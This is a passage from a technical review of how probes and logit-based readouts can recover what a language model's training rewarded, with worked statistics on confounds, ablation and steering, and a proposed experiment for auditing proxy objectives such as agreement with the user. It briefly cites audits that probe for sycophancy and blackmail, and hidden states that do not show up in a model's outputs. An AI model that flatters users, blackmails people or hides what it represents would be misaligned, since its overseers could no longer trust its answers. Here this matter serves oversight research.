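| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The 256 most toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and about 3% in Llama. The rest comes from small changes spread over the whole network. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, an earlier version of the work, used a different calculation and attributed 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity to deactivated toxic neurons.

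The fourth column includes every neuron that contributed less to the toxic direction after DPO than before. In two models, changing only these neurons reduced toxicity more than DPO did, as expected, because the selection leaves out the neurons whose contribution DPO increased. A stronger test used no information from the DPO-trained models. Yang and colleagues adjusted the activity of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, choosing whether to raise or lower each one based on its output vector and original activity. In Llama, this reduced toxicity to 0.241, the same as DPO, though the text overlapped somewhat less with reference passages from Wikipedia.

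A search for one neuron or a small group that stores the reward would therefore find little of what DPO did to these models. The neurons that produce toxic language are still there, so a probe could probably detect toxicity equally well whether training had penalized it or ignored it. The penalty shows up as changes in the neurons' activity, but these are tiny for most neurons. The change averaged 0.66% in Llama, and nearly half of the neurons in each model moved toward toxicity. Yang and colleagues could add up these changes because they had a toxicity probe to measure them against. A researcher who didn't know that the training was about toxicity would first have to guess which direction to measure along.

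## Telling a value signal from something that goes along with it

A readout can predict success by measuring something that accompanies value, such as the length of a question, the wording of an answer or the model's choice of next step. Researchers can rule out many of these explanations with a few extra measurements, most of which don't require retraining the language model.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

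The easiest check is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. Shuffling breaks any real link between the inputs and the labels, so the new score shows how well a probe can do by chance. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, trained a probe on only 120 messages to tell whether someone sharing their own work wants praise or criticism. At one layer, a probe trained on shuffled labels reached an accuracy of 0.61, so an accuracy of 0.60 with the true labels would not have been evidence of a real signal at that layer.

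A flexible probe can also memorize. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a meaningless task alongside the real one. The real task was to label each word as a noun, a verb or another of 45 parts of speech. In the *control task*, each word got a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help with these labels, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

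| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the largest does nearly as well with random labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that the hidden states encode parts of speech. Xu and colleagues' value probe was about the size of that largest probe. Memorizing problems can help a value probe on new attempts at the problems it was trained on, but not on problems it has never seen.

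*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on a control task must come from the probe alone. If the hidden states make each word easy to identify, even a simple probe will learn random labels more easily. Selectivity is therefore better for comparing probes on the same hidden states than as an absolute measure.

For value probes, shuffling labels only within groups that share a suspected confound is more useful than shuffling them across groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into another run. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers shuffled labels among states at the same position, which left position as the only thing a control probe could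 learn. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the control probes' by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model.

A value estimate is a number rather than a category, so accuracy doesn't apply. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) instead uses

error reduction = 1 − (probe's error / error with shuffled labels)

If a value probe is off by 0.12 on average and the shuffled version by 0.20, the reduction is 0.40.

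### What the words alone can predict

A probe that passes these checks may still detect only the wording of the text. Kwon therefore wrote eight phrasings of each wish, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth. On the unseen phrasings, a classifier that only counted words had an accuracy of 0.48, no better than guessing, while the probe reached 1.00 at layer 24. When Kwon let the wording reveal the answer, the probe had perfect accuracy even at layer 6, compared with 0.74 at that layer when the wording did not reveal it.

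Predictions of success don't always pass this test. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) took pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, and cut them off after 48 tokens, before either had stated a result. A probe on the hidden states picked the right answer in 71% of 237 pairs, while a classifier based on word frequencies picked it in 76%. On another set of questions, the probe beat the text classifiers overall, but the 57 pairs held out for a final test were too few to confirm that it was better than the stronger text classifier.

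A probe for correctness can also succeed by detecting features of the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes tests that mix easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training data ended. The model gets the recent ones wrong, so a probe can predict correctness just by detecting a mention of 2025. The researchers added questions about obscure older facts that the model got wrong too. They also trained a simple classifier on the question's year, subject, length and keywords, and counted a probe as evidence of internal knowledge only if it beat that classifier.

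### Easy questions and good attempts

The same problem is harder to notice when the confound is task difficulty. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a model attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor could give every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, without looking at the attempt.

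There are ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both attempts are at the same task and have the same score, which counts as half right. The predictor gets the last pair wrong. Its AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, although it can't tell a good attempt from a bad one. In general,

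overall AUROC = s × AUROC within tasks + (1 − s) × AUROC between tasks

where s is the share of pairs that come from the same task. Here s is 0.18, but in a benchmark of 500 tasks with ten attempts each, it was only 0.0007. The overall figure then hardly depends on whether a readout can compare attempts.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) applied this analysis to a published result in which a probe predicted success from the first four tokens of an answer. Bulut rebuilt the probe for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, using a public set of 128 math problems with 256 attempts each. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.849 overall, close to the published 0.84, but only 0.496 within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures.

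Logit readouts have the same weakness. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested whether the logit gap, a measure of the model's certainty about each token, predicts correct answers.

| Predictor | Overall | Same task only |
|---|---|---|
| Task's failure rate, coding agents | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Probe after four tokens, math | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| Logit gap | 0.799 | 0.583 |
| Coding agent's text and behavior after 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

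Before the solver writes anything, its value is its chance of solving the problem, so a good estimate of it should track difficulty. Xu and colleagues make their main forecasts at this point, so the forecasts may be estimates of value even though every attempt at a problem has the same reading, which makes the AUROC within a problem exactly 0.5.

A score near 0.5 can also mean there is nothing to detect yet. If every attempt has a 50% chance of success after four tokens, even a perfect value estimate can't rank them. Bulut later trained a probe on differences within problems, and its AUROC rose from 0.49 after four tokens to 0.56 after 32. Most of the signal came from three problems that the model rarely failed. In two of these, the failures were much shorter than the successes because the model had answered without reasoning.

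In coding agents, a predictor based on text and behavior also improved over time. Among runs that lasted at least ten turns, its AUROC within tasks rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Probes on hidden states averaged only 0.509 and 0.513 for two models over the first ten turns. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues added a feature that stated the outcome, the same procedure scored 1.000, so the low results didn't come from a broken test. For one of the models, they could rule out an average effect above roughly 0.55, but not a smaller effect.

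They also found that the timing of some tests leaks information about the outcome. Taking a reading a quarter of the way through each run requires knowing how long the run will last, and length predicts failure. One published monitor had an AUROC of 0.630 at that point, but only 0.566 when the reading was taken after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run.

SWIFT and Hista, which compare answers or partial solutions to the same problem, provide better evidence than probes with high overall scores.

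### Value and the next step

Neurons that encode an animal's policy can pass a standard test for value neurons. The risk of mistaking policy for value is greater in a language model because its output is its policy, so the later layers must compute the probability of each next token. Any hidden state that helps to predict success may do so because it encodes these probabilities.

Suppose the solver reaches two points, A and B, and has two next steps to choose from at each. The steps at A have Q-values of 0.80 and 0.30, and those at B have 0.60 and 0.10. If the reference model finds both steps equally likely and β is 0.5, the best policy takes the better step 73% of the time at both points. A signal that encodes the policy is therefore the same at A and B, but one that encodes value is 0.20 lower at B.

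At any one point in a solution, the more probable next step also has the higher Q-value, so a researcher has to compare different points to separate value from probability. If the points come from different problems, difficulty could explain the result. Comparing two partial solutions to the same problem, with similar next-step probabilities but different measured chances of success, avoids both confounds. A researcher can also use the probabilities as a baseline and test whether adding the hidden states improves predictions of success.

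The choice of labels also affects what a probe measures. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, had language models navigate a grid. They stopped the reasoning at some token, made the model name its next move, and trained a probe to predict that move. This probe measures the policy by design. They trained another probe to predict whether the goal was to the left or right. Those labels come from the grid rather than the model's output, but the two kinds of label still overlap because a model that navigates well will usually move toward the goal.

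Confidence and the decision to backtrack are similarly hard to separate. Cheng and colleagues' confidence and commitment directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.028, but random directions are also nearly perpendicular. The two directions affected stated confidence unequally, which is better evidence that they measure different things.

### Other models, other rewards and new domains

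Researchers need to run the same test on the reference model before attributing a signal to preference training. Kwon's probe scored 0.99 on two models that had only learned to predict text, almost the same as on their instruction-tuned versions, so the later training had not created the distinction between wanting praise and wanting criticism.

A model trained with a different reward gives a stricter test, as long as the readout stays the same. Marks and colleagues swapped their probes' labels along with the reward, so the probes' accuracy couldn't show which reward training had used. Jiang and colleagues kept the same axis for all their word-preference models, so a general effect of DPO would have raised the readings of the other models' words too.

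Researchers can decode the value of rewards that a model never received. Jao and Lampinen (2026), in *Value Probes*, had a separate model score conversations with Gemma 3 for behaviors such as sycophancy and blackmail. They defined the value of each turn as its score plus 0.9 times the value of the next turn, then trained linear probes on Gemma's activations to predict it. They then ran a search that kept several conversations open and used the probes to choose which to continue. This raised the highest scores by about half compared with a standard audit. Because the scores came from the audit rather than from Gemma's training, a probe that predicts future reward doesn't show that training used that reward.

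Testing a probe in a new domain can reveal that it learned something specific to the old one. Kwon worried that the probe might detect warm language rather than a wish for praise, so he tested it on warm and neutral messages, with and without that wish. Probes trained and tested on messages of the same tone were perfectly accurate. When Kwon trained them on warm messages and tested them on neutral ones, accuracy was 0.83 for one model and 0.63 for another, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Some of the signal carried over in both models, but much less in the second.

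### What ablation and steering add

These checks don't show whether the model uses the signal. *Ablation*, which means removing a signal to see what changes, can help answer that. Xu and colleagues found that zeroing 1% of coordinates greatly reduced math accuracy. As a further control, they trained a similar probe to predict the next token and zeroed the coordinates it selected, which did no harm. But zeroing coordinates selected by Wanda, a method that uses the sizes of both weights and activations, lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 48.2% in one layer. Coordinates chosen without reference to reward can therefore also be important.

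The factual-recall results are the main evidence that the damage was specific. Zeroing the value neurons in one layer raised accuracy on one set of factual questions from 42.6% to 46.2% and lowered it on another from 27.2% to 24.2%. However, general damage can look specific when tasks differ in length. If it left each step 95% reliable, a one-step answer would be right 95% of the time, but a ten-step solution would be right only about 60% of the time. A better comparison would use tasks of similar length and difficulty that differ in whether an estimate of success would help.

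Ablation can also miss a signal that the model uses if other directions carry the same information. That may be why removing the preference vector hardly changed Gemma's choices.

A model may also fail to act on information that a probe can decode perfectly. In Kwon's main model, the probe always identified people who wanted praise, but the model gave 35% of them feedback they hadn't asked for. Steering with a difference-of-means direction at layer 24, where the probe did best, didn't fix this. Kwon then used the probe's weights as the direction and searched other layers, and steering at layer 30 raised the share of appropriate replies from 65% to 98%. The layer where a probe reads a signal best may therefore be a poor place to change it.

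Such a search can find a layer that works only by chance, so Kwon also chose the layer and strength using half of the examples and confirmed the effect on the other half. But steering shows what a direction can do when artificially changed, which may differ from what it normally does. At the strength that worked, steering could make the model withhold criticism even from people who had explicitly asked for it.

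Steering sometimes changes only the probe's reading. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), a probe predicted how difficult a problem was for the model. Steering changed the probe's reading but not the length of the model's reasoning, which should have changed if the model used this estimate to decide how long to think. The changed reading isn't evidence by itself, because adding the probe's direction to a hidden state automatically raises the probe's weighted sum. A stronger push might have changed the length, but the paper reports only one strength.

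### Directions that change during a conversation

Even a readout that passes all these tests may stop working later in the same conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this with a direction for factual accuracy in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They filled in "yes" or "no" after a question and trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones. For each question, they then calculated

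margin = score of the true answer − score of the false answer

If the true answer scores 2 and the false one −1, the margin is 3. A negative margin means the probe ranks the false answer higher.

When a user said it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, the margins became negative. A direction for ethics also reversed. The probe might have been detecting which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe that also had to be right on opposite day.

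They tested the new probe during a conversation about whether the model was conscious, and another about chakras in which the model ended up describing itself as a god. The probe still ranked true answers above false ones for general science questions, but it now did the reverse for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's own accuracy also fell, from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

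Replaying a script that the model hadn't written caused the same reversal. When the script had two copies of a model argue about consciousness, the margins switched back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction stories that were clearly presented as fiction had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the role the model is playing. They tested only a few conversations, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma hardly changed.

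This work didn't measure expected reward, but the results suggest that a value probe's readings could also reverse. Testing the probe on unrelated questions partway through a conversation might miss the reversal, because results on general questions still looked normal. The test would have to use situations from the conversation's topic whose value is already known. Steering isn't a safe alternative, because Lampinen and colleagues found that the same intervention could have opposite effects at different turns.

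### Agents with a known critic

Small reinforcement learning agents let researchers test a readout against a value estimate known to exist. In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues used PPO to train agents to play Pong. They mainly studied an agent whose policy and critic were separate networks. The critic outputs its value estimate, so they could look for the same quantity in each network's activations.

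They first tried to find the value signal without labels. In Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a situation worth 0.4 to one player is worth −0.4 to the other. They trained a probe to give opposite numbers to the two players' views of the same moment, with an extra term to keep it from outputting zero every time. This worked in the critic's late layers. In the policy network and the critic's early layers, the probe tracked which side the ball was on or which side it was approaching. Those features also reverse when the players swap views, so they satisfy the same condition as value.

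A probe did find value in the policy network when it was trained with the critic's outputs as labels. But Dumas and colleagues judged this from visualizations and didn't measure how closely the probe matched the critic or the actual rewards. Such a probe could also be using the ball's position, which helps predict who will win the point.

The critic was also an imperfect standard, because it rated most situations as about even until the ball had passed a player. Monte Carlo estimation would be a better standard. A reader of the study suggested moving the paddle so that it misses the ball by increasing amounts. If the ball stays in the same place, a probe that detects only the ball won't respond, but one that measures value should.

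## Probes and logit readouts compared

Language models rarely have a critic like the Pong agent's to check a readout against, but researchers can compare a probe with the log ratio on the same answer.

| | Probe on hidden states | Log ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Activations of the trained model | Token probabilities from the trained model and the reference model |
| Labels | Needed to fit the weights | Not needed |
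| What it estimates | Whatever the labels record, such as eventual success | How much training raised an answer's probability |
| Level or difference | A level, if the labels have one | Only differences between answers to the same prompt |
| Typical failure | Detects something that accompanies the labels, or that the model doesn't use | Depends on exact wording, unfinished training or the wrong reference model |

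Most of these differences come from the labels used to fit a probe. A researcher must decide what to look for before fitting one, whereas anyone with both models can calculate the log ratio, even for answers that nobody has scored. The labels let the probe estimate the solver's chance of success as a number, such as 0.30, which the log ratio can't do alone. Some methods use both sources. POISE, for example, adds token uncertainty to hidden states.

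When developers don't release the reference model, *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets that model's probability to 1, so the score depends only on the trained model's probability. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose the preferred answer's reward is 0.1 higher and β is 0.1. The best policy then multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by e, or about 2.7. If the reference model made the rejected answer ten times as likely as the preferred one, the rejected answer is still about 3.7 times as likely after training. The probability alone therefore ranks the rejected answer higher, while the log ratio ranks the two correctly. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) similarly notes that the best policy favors the preferred answer only if the reference model didn't disfavor it too strongly.

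### The same data and two kinds of reward model

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the closest controlled comparison in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained two kinds of reward model from each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. An *explicit* reward model scores an answer with a weighted sum of the hidden state at the end of the answer, while an *implicit* one uses β times the log ratio. Both kinds learned from the same pairs of answers with the same Bradley–Terry loss, and training could change the whole network in both.

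For general chat, they trained on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They tested the models on new pairs, on those pairs after GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the answers, and on math and code. In a second experiment, they trained on 1,000 pairs of right and wrong solutions from the RewardMATH dataset. Both kinds of model ranked over 99% of their training pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, so a worse fit to the training data can't explain the differences below.

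| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased chat answers | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | Chat answers in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat | Chat answers in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Chat | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | RewardBench math | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Math | New RewardMATH solutions | 97.1% | 97.2% |
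| Math | RewardBench math | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |
| Math | Chat answers | 48.7% | 47.5% |

The explicit models did better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed, the implicit models did as well or better, though neither kind worked when trained on math and tested on chat. Razin and colleagues leave open why the implicit models had an advantage on new subjects. A better grasp of correctness is unlikely to be the reason, since the implicit models did far better on RewardBench math after training on chat than after training on math.

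Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found a different pattern in an earlier paper, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. Explicit and implicit reward models were about equally accurate on new pairs from the training dataset. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate over 90% of the time, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and up to 7% lower. Those datasets covered conversation, question answering and summaries, which are closer to the training data than math is to chat. Lin and colleagues also trained the two kinds of model with different learning rates and numbers of passes through the data, which makes their comparison less controlled.

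### Why the implicit reward depends on exact tokens

Razin and colleagues isolated the effect of wording in a small experiment with prompts that asked whether a model agreed with a statement. They wrote four agreeing answers, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four disagreeing ones, such as "My judgement: no", and trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. They then tested new wordings, such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked only 2% correctly. Accuracy would have been near 50% if training had not affected the new wordings, so training must have made the implicit models favor disagreement in those wordings.

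To explain this, they worked out how one training step changes the reward of an answer outside the training data. They simplified the problem by keeping the hidden states fixed. For an explicit reward model, the change is proportional to

new answer's hidden state · (preferred answer's hidden state − rejected answer's hidden state)

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Suppose the preferred answer's hidden state is (2, 1) and the rejected answer's is (0, 1), so the difference is (2, 0). A new agreeing answer at (1.5, 2) gains 3 units, and a new disagreeing answer at (0.2, 2) gains 0.4. The new answers end up in the right order even if they share no words with the training answers.

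For an implicit reward model, every token in the new answer interacts with every token in the training answers. Each pair of tokens contributes the product of the hidden states just before them, multiplied by a weight. For a token in the preferred answer, the weight is

match − P(new token at the training position) − P(training token at the new position) + overlap

Here match is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The overlap is found by multiplying the two probabilities of each token in the vocabulary and adding up the products. Suppose that at both positions the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "certainly" 0.3 and "sure" 0.1, which makes the overlap 0.46. If the preferred answer used "yes", the weights are:

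- 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.46 = 0.26 for a new answer with "yes"
- 0 − 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.46 = −0.44 for a new answer with "certainly"

Probabilities add up to 1, so making one word more likely takes probability from its synonyms. If the hidden states before the tokens are similar, training on "yes" therefore lowers the reward for "certainly". Tokens in the rejected answer have the opposite effect.

When answers are one token long and the hidden states stay fixed, each training step changes only the logits of the two tokens in the training pair. Two tokens that never appear in training keep their original logits, so their log ratios stay equal and the implicit reward can't rank one above the other. Razin and colleagues prove this for any arrangement of the fixed hidden states. An explicit reward model can still rank the unseen tokens if the hidden states separate good answers from bad ones.

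In the agreement experiment, the hidden states separated the answers even before reward training. The direction that best separated the original answers at that stage also ranked all of the paraphrases correctly in the chat models and about 97% in the base models. That direction is in effect a linear probe, so a probe can handle new wordings well without detecting anything that preference training added.

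The gap also remained when the explicit model averaged the hidden states of all the tokens, and when the implicit model had no reference model, so neither of these differences between the models explains it.

The log ratio can work better with a different training target. Ordinary training constrains only its total over a whole answer, which many divisions among the tokens can produce. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, instead trained the running total, divided by the number of tokens so far, to predict after every token whether the solution would end up correct. They tested this on ProcessBench, where a reward model has to locate the mistakes in a solution. The scores are F1, where higher is better:

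| Reward model | Qwen3, 0.6B | Qwen3, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Log ratio trained on finished solutions | 25.4 | 42.2 |
| Log ratio trained after every token | 39.1 | 45.6 |
| Explicit reward model | 38.2 | 45.3 |

The log ratio can therefore estimate value about as well as an explicit model if researchers train it to do so, but someone examining another developer's model can't choose how it was trained.

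### Whether judging is easier than generating

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proposes another reason why training an explicit reward model first tends to work better. It argues that, for many tasks, judging an answer is simpler than producing one, so a network can learn to do it from fewer examples. In its experiments on summaries, reward models that scored whole answers were more accurate than ones built from token probabilities, and using a reference model lowered accuracy further. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked summaries about as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

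Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model, though it is also a policy, can judge answers accurately without being able to generate correct ones reliably. It can rank every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin of δ without raising the total probability of the correct answers by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = 0.02 and β = 0.01, that factor is about 7.4. If the reference model finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained model could judge perfectly and still find one only about seven times in a billion.

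They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 1,000 networks of ten points, with one valid and one invalid route for each. On new networks, the implicit reward model picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit one 98.0%. The implicit model never produced a valid route when it had to write one itself.

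The experiment shows that an implicit reward model can judge responses without being able to generate them. The result also fits the token-based explanation, because all the routes use the same ten numbers and the test contains no unfamiliar wording. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of generating could still help explain why DPO often produces worse policies than training against an explicit reward model.

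### From reward models to finished policies

Razin and colleagues trained both networks to be reward models, whereas an auditor has a finished policy and can fit only a probe. An explicit reward model has an advantage over a probe because training also adapts its hidden states, as it does a critic's. The results for implicit rewards carry over more directly, because every policy trained with DPO is also an implicit reward model. But if the developer used PPO or GRPO, nobody trained the log ratio to rank pairs of answers.

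Even with DPO, the log ratio may not match people's preferences, though it correctly describes how the policy changed. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three possible answers and a policy with one adjustable parameter. If people compare one pair of answers much more often than the others, DPO can reverse some of their preferences and lower the expected reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that when a model is too limited to represent the ideal policy, DPO may miss the best policy the model can represent, while training against an explicit reward model still finds it.

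A few experiments have compared hidden states and outputs in finished models, though none used the log ratio. Guo and colleagues used correctness labels to train SWIFT, a small linear readout, on either a model's hidden states or only its logits. With a single answer per problem, the three language models solved an average of 45.7% of math problems. Using SWIFT to choose among several answers raised this to 52.8% with the logits and 57.5% with the hidden states. The logit version achieved about 60% of the hidden-state version's improvement, although the hidden-state version could read every layer.

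Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half each contained one error. A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model answered "YES" every time, but the gap between its "YES" and "NO" logits still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. A probe reached 0.964. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.980 and 0.989.

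The small model ranked the conclusions well, but its logit gap was far too high for all of them. Subtracting the same constant from every gap raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. The base version had a similar bias toward "YES", so preference training hadn't created it. An auditor who looked only at the answers might have concluded that training had rewarded agreement.

Probes have a much larger advantage on questions that invite common misconceptions. On such questions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.48 for a model's own estimate that an answer is true and 0.93 for a readout based on hidden states. On three standard question sets, the two performed about equally, with 0.93 to 0.95 for the model's estimate and 0.91 to 0.97 for the readout. The model confidently repeats the misconceptions, so you can't tell from its output that they are false. But the hidden-state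 readout had labels for what is true, and it might have learned to recognize popular myths. For an auditor, the outputs could be better evidence because they show which answers the model favors.

### When the two readouts disagree

Suppose a user gives a wrong answer to the solver's equation. The log ratio is higher for a reply that agrees with the user, but a probe for correctness gives a higher reading to a reply that corrects the mistake. With only one of these readings, a researcher might conclude that training rewarded agreement, or that the model aims at the truth. With both, the researcher has several explanations to test:

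- The readouts may both be right about different quantities. Training could have favored agreement while the model still represents which answer is correct. In a copy trained to be correct, the log ratio should then change sides and the probe should not.
- The outputs may contain the right ranking at the wrong level, as in the small Qwen model. This applies when a researcher compares a probe with a model's yes-or-no answers, and subtracting a constant from the logit gap should remove most of the disagreement.
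- The hidden states may contain information that the outputs don't express. Villuri and colleagues call this concealment, but it doesn't imply any intent to deceive. The probe should keep its advantage on new kinds of examples, and no constant should fix the outputs.
- The probe may have learned the wording or the difficulty of the question. A classifier that sees only the text should then do about as well. When Villuri and colleagues had a model write its own conclusions, ten visible features such as length predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe.
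- The log ratio may depend on the wording of the two replies. Averaging it over several paraphrases of each reply should change the result.
- The researcher may have the wrong reference model, or training may have stopped far from the optimum. Saved checkpoints can help to test both.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes for truth with models' stated probabilities. In many cases, the probes did better only because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers. In some others, each readout did better on different questions, and combining them raised accuracy.

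Agreement between a probe and a logit readout is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measures, because the model computes its probabilities from the hidden states that the probe reads. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found only moderate correlations between probe scores and sentence probabilities. But the hidden states also predicted the probabilities fairly well, and adding the probabilities to the probe hardly improved it. The two readouts can therefore share an error, such as a preference for long answers.

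### An experiment to compare them directly

Researchers would need to test both readouts on fully trained policies with known rewards to settle which one better recovers a training reward. Marks and colleagues knew the reward for every word in their film reviews, but they tested only probes, and only on small models.

A larger experiment could train copies of one language model on different rewards: correct answers, agreement with the user, short answers, and a mixture of these. Each reward would need several copies with different random seeds. Some copies would use DPO and others reinforcement learning with a known penalty. Another group, trained on random scores, would show how much the readouts change after any training at all.

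The probe's labels need the most care. To avoid teaching the probe the reward, as Marks and colleagues' labels did, researchers could fit it only to examples on which all the rewards agree, such as a short, correct reply to a user who is right, paired with a long, wrong reply that disagrees. They would then test it on examples where the rewards conflict, using the same examples and fitting procedure for every copy and the reference model. If the probe scored correct replies higher in every model, it would be detecting something that training hadn't changed. If it scored replies according to each copy's own reward, the hidden states would have to differ in a way that depends on the reward.

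Researchers would compare each readout with every reward, using only answers to the same prompt. Suppose the log ratio has a correlation of 0.6 with agreement in the copies trained to agree. This would be good evidence if the correlation were near zero in the other copies, but not if it were 0.5 in the copies trained for correctness. To test forecasts of success, researchers would also need Monte Carlo estimates from each copy's partial answers. They could compare a probe's forecasts with these estimates directly, but for the log ratio they could only compare differences between forecasts with differences between estimates.

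The researchers would test both readouts on new prompts, then on paraphrased and translated answers, then on new subjects. They would have to recalculate the reward for short answers after paraphrasing, because a paraphrase might be longer than the original. If paraphrasing reduced the log ratio's accuracy much more than the probe's, Razin and colleagues' finding would extend to finished policies.

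Swapping output weights between checkpoints could also show where training made its changes. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes computing logits from one checkpoint's final hidden state with another checkpoint's output weights. Here, researchers could combine a trained copy's hidden states with the reference model's output weights. If the combination still favored agreement more than the reference model did, training must have changed the hidden states, and a probe could detect that change. If the effect disappeared, it would depend on the trained copy's output weights, and a probe on the hidden states could miss it.

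## Using readouts to find a proxy objective

An auditor examining a finished model often doesn't know what its training rewarded, and the developers may not fully know either. The auditor can still test for a particular proxy by finding cases where the proxy and the intended goal favor different answers.

### When length and quality disagree

The auditor first lists candidate proxies, such as length or agreement with the user. For each one, the auditor collects pairs of answers in which the better answer scores lower on the proxy, then checks which answer has the higher readout.

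Suppose an auditor has 1,000 pairs of answers, and people have judged which answer in each pair is better. The better answer is the longer one in 850 pairs and the shorter one in the other 150. A readout that tracks only length picks the better answer 85% of the time, but it is wrong in every pair where length and quality disagree. Two other readouts could have the same overall score:

| What the readout follows | 850 pairs that agree | 150 pairs that disagree | All pairs |
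|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| Quality, with random errors | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| A confident tone | 92% | 45% | 85% |

The last row assumes that the better answer sounds more confident in 782 of the 850 pairs and 68 of the 150. With only 150 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 42% and 58%, so 45% looks like chance. That score rules out a readout that follows length alone, but not one that follows something the auditor didn't list. A single surprising reading, such as the negative value a probe gave "precious", is even weaker evidence.

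A real readout may follow both length and quality. The auditor can estimate how much each one counts by fitting

difference in readings = a × difference in quality + b × difference in length

If a is 2 per point of quality and b is 0.5 per hundred words, 400 extra words make up for one point of quality. Pairs in which quality and length move in opposite directions matter most for this estimate, because in the others they rise together.

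The reference model needs the same test. If its readout already scored the longer answer higher in 60% of the disagreements, and the trained model's readout does so in 62%, preference training probably didn't cause the bias.

Pairs of equally good answers are also useful. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the behavior of a 20-billion-parameter model on both conflicts and ties. The model had to reach a goal square in a grid. It always succeeded in grids where it needed a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. In other grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs.

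Even a slight attraction to the key can decide a tie, but a detour shows that the attraction can sometimes outweigh the goal. The goal here came from a prompt rather than from training. An auditor could test a readout in the same two ways, using equally good answers of different lengths and good short answers paired with worse long ones.

### An audit of a planted objective

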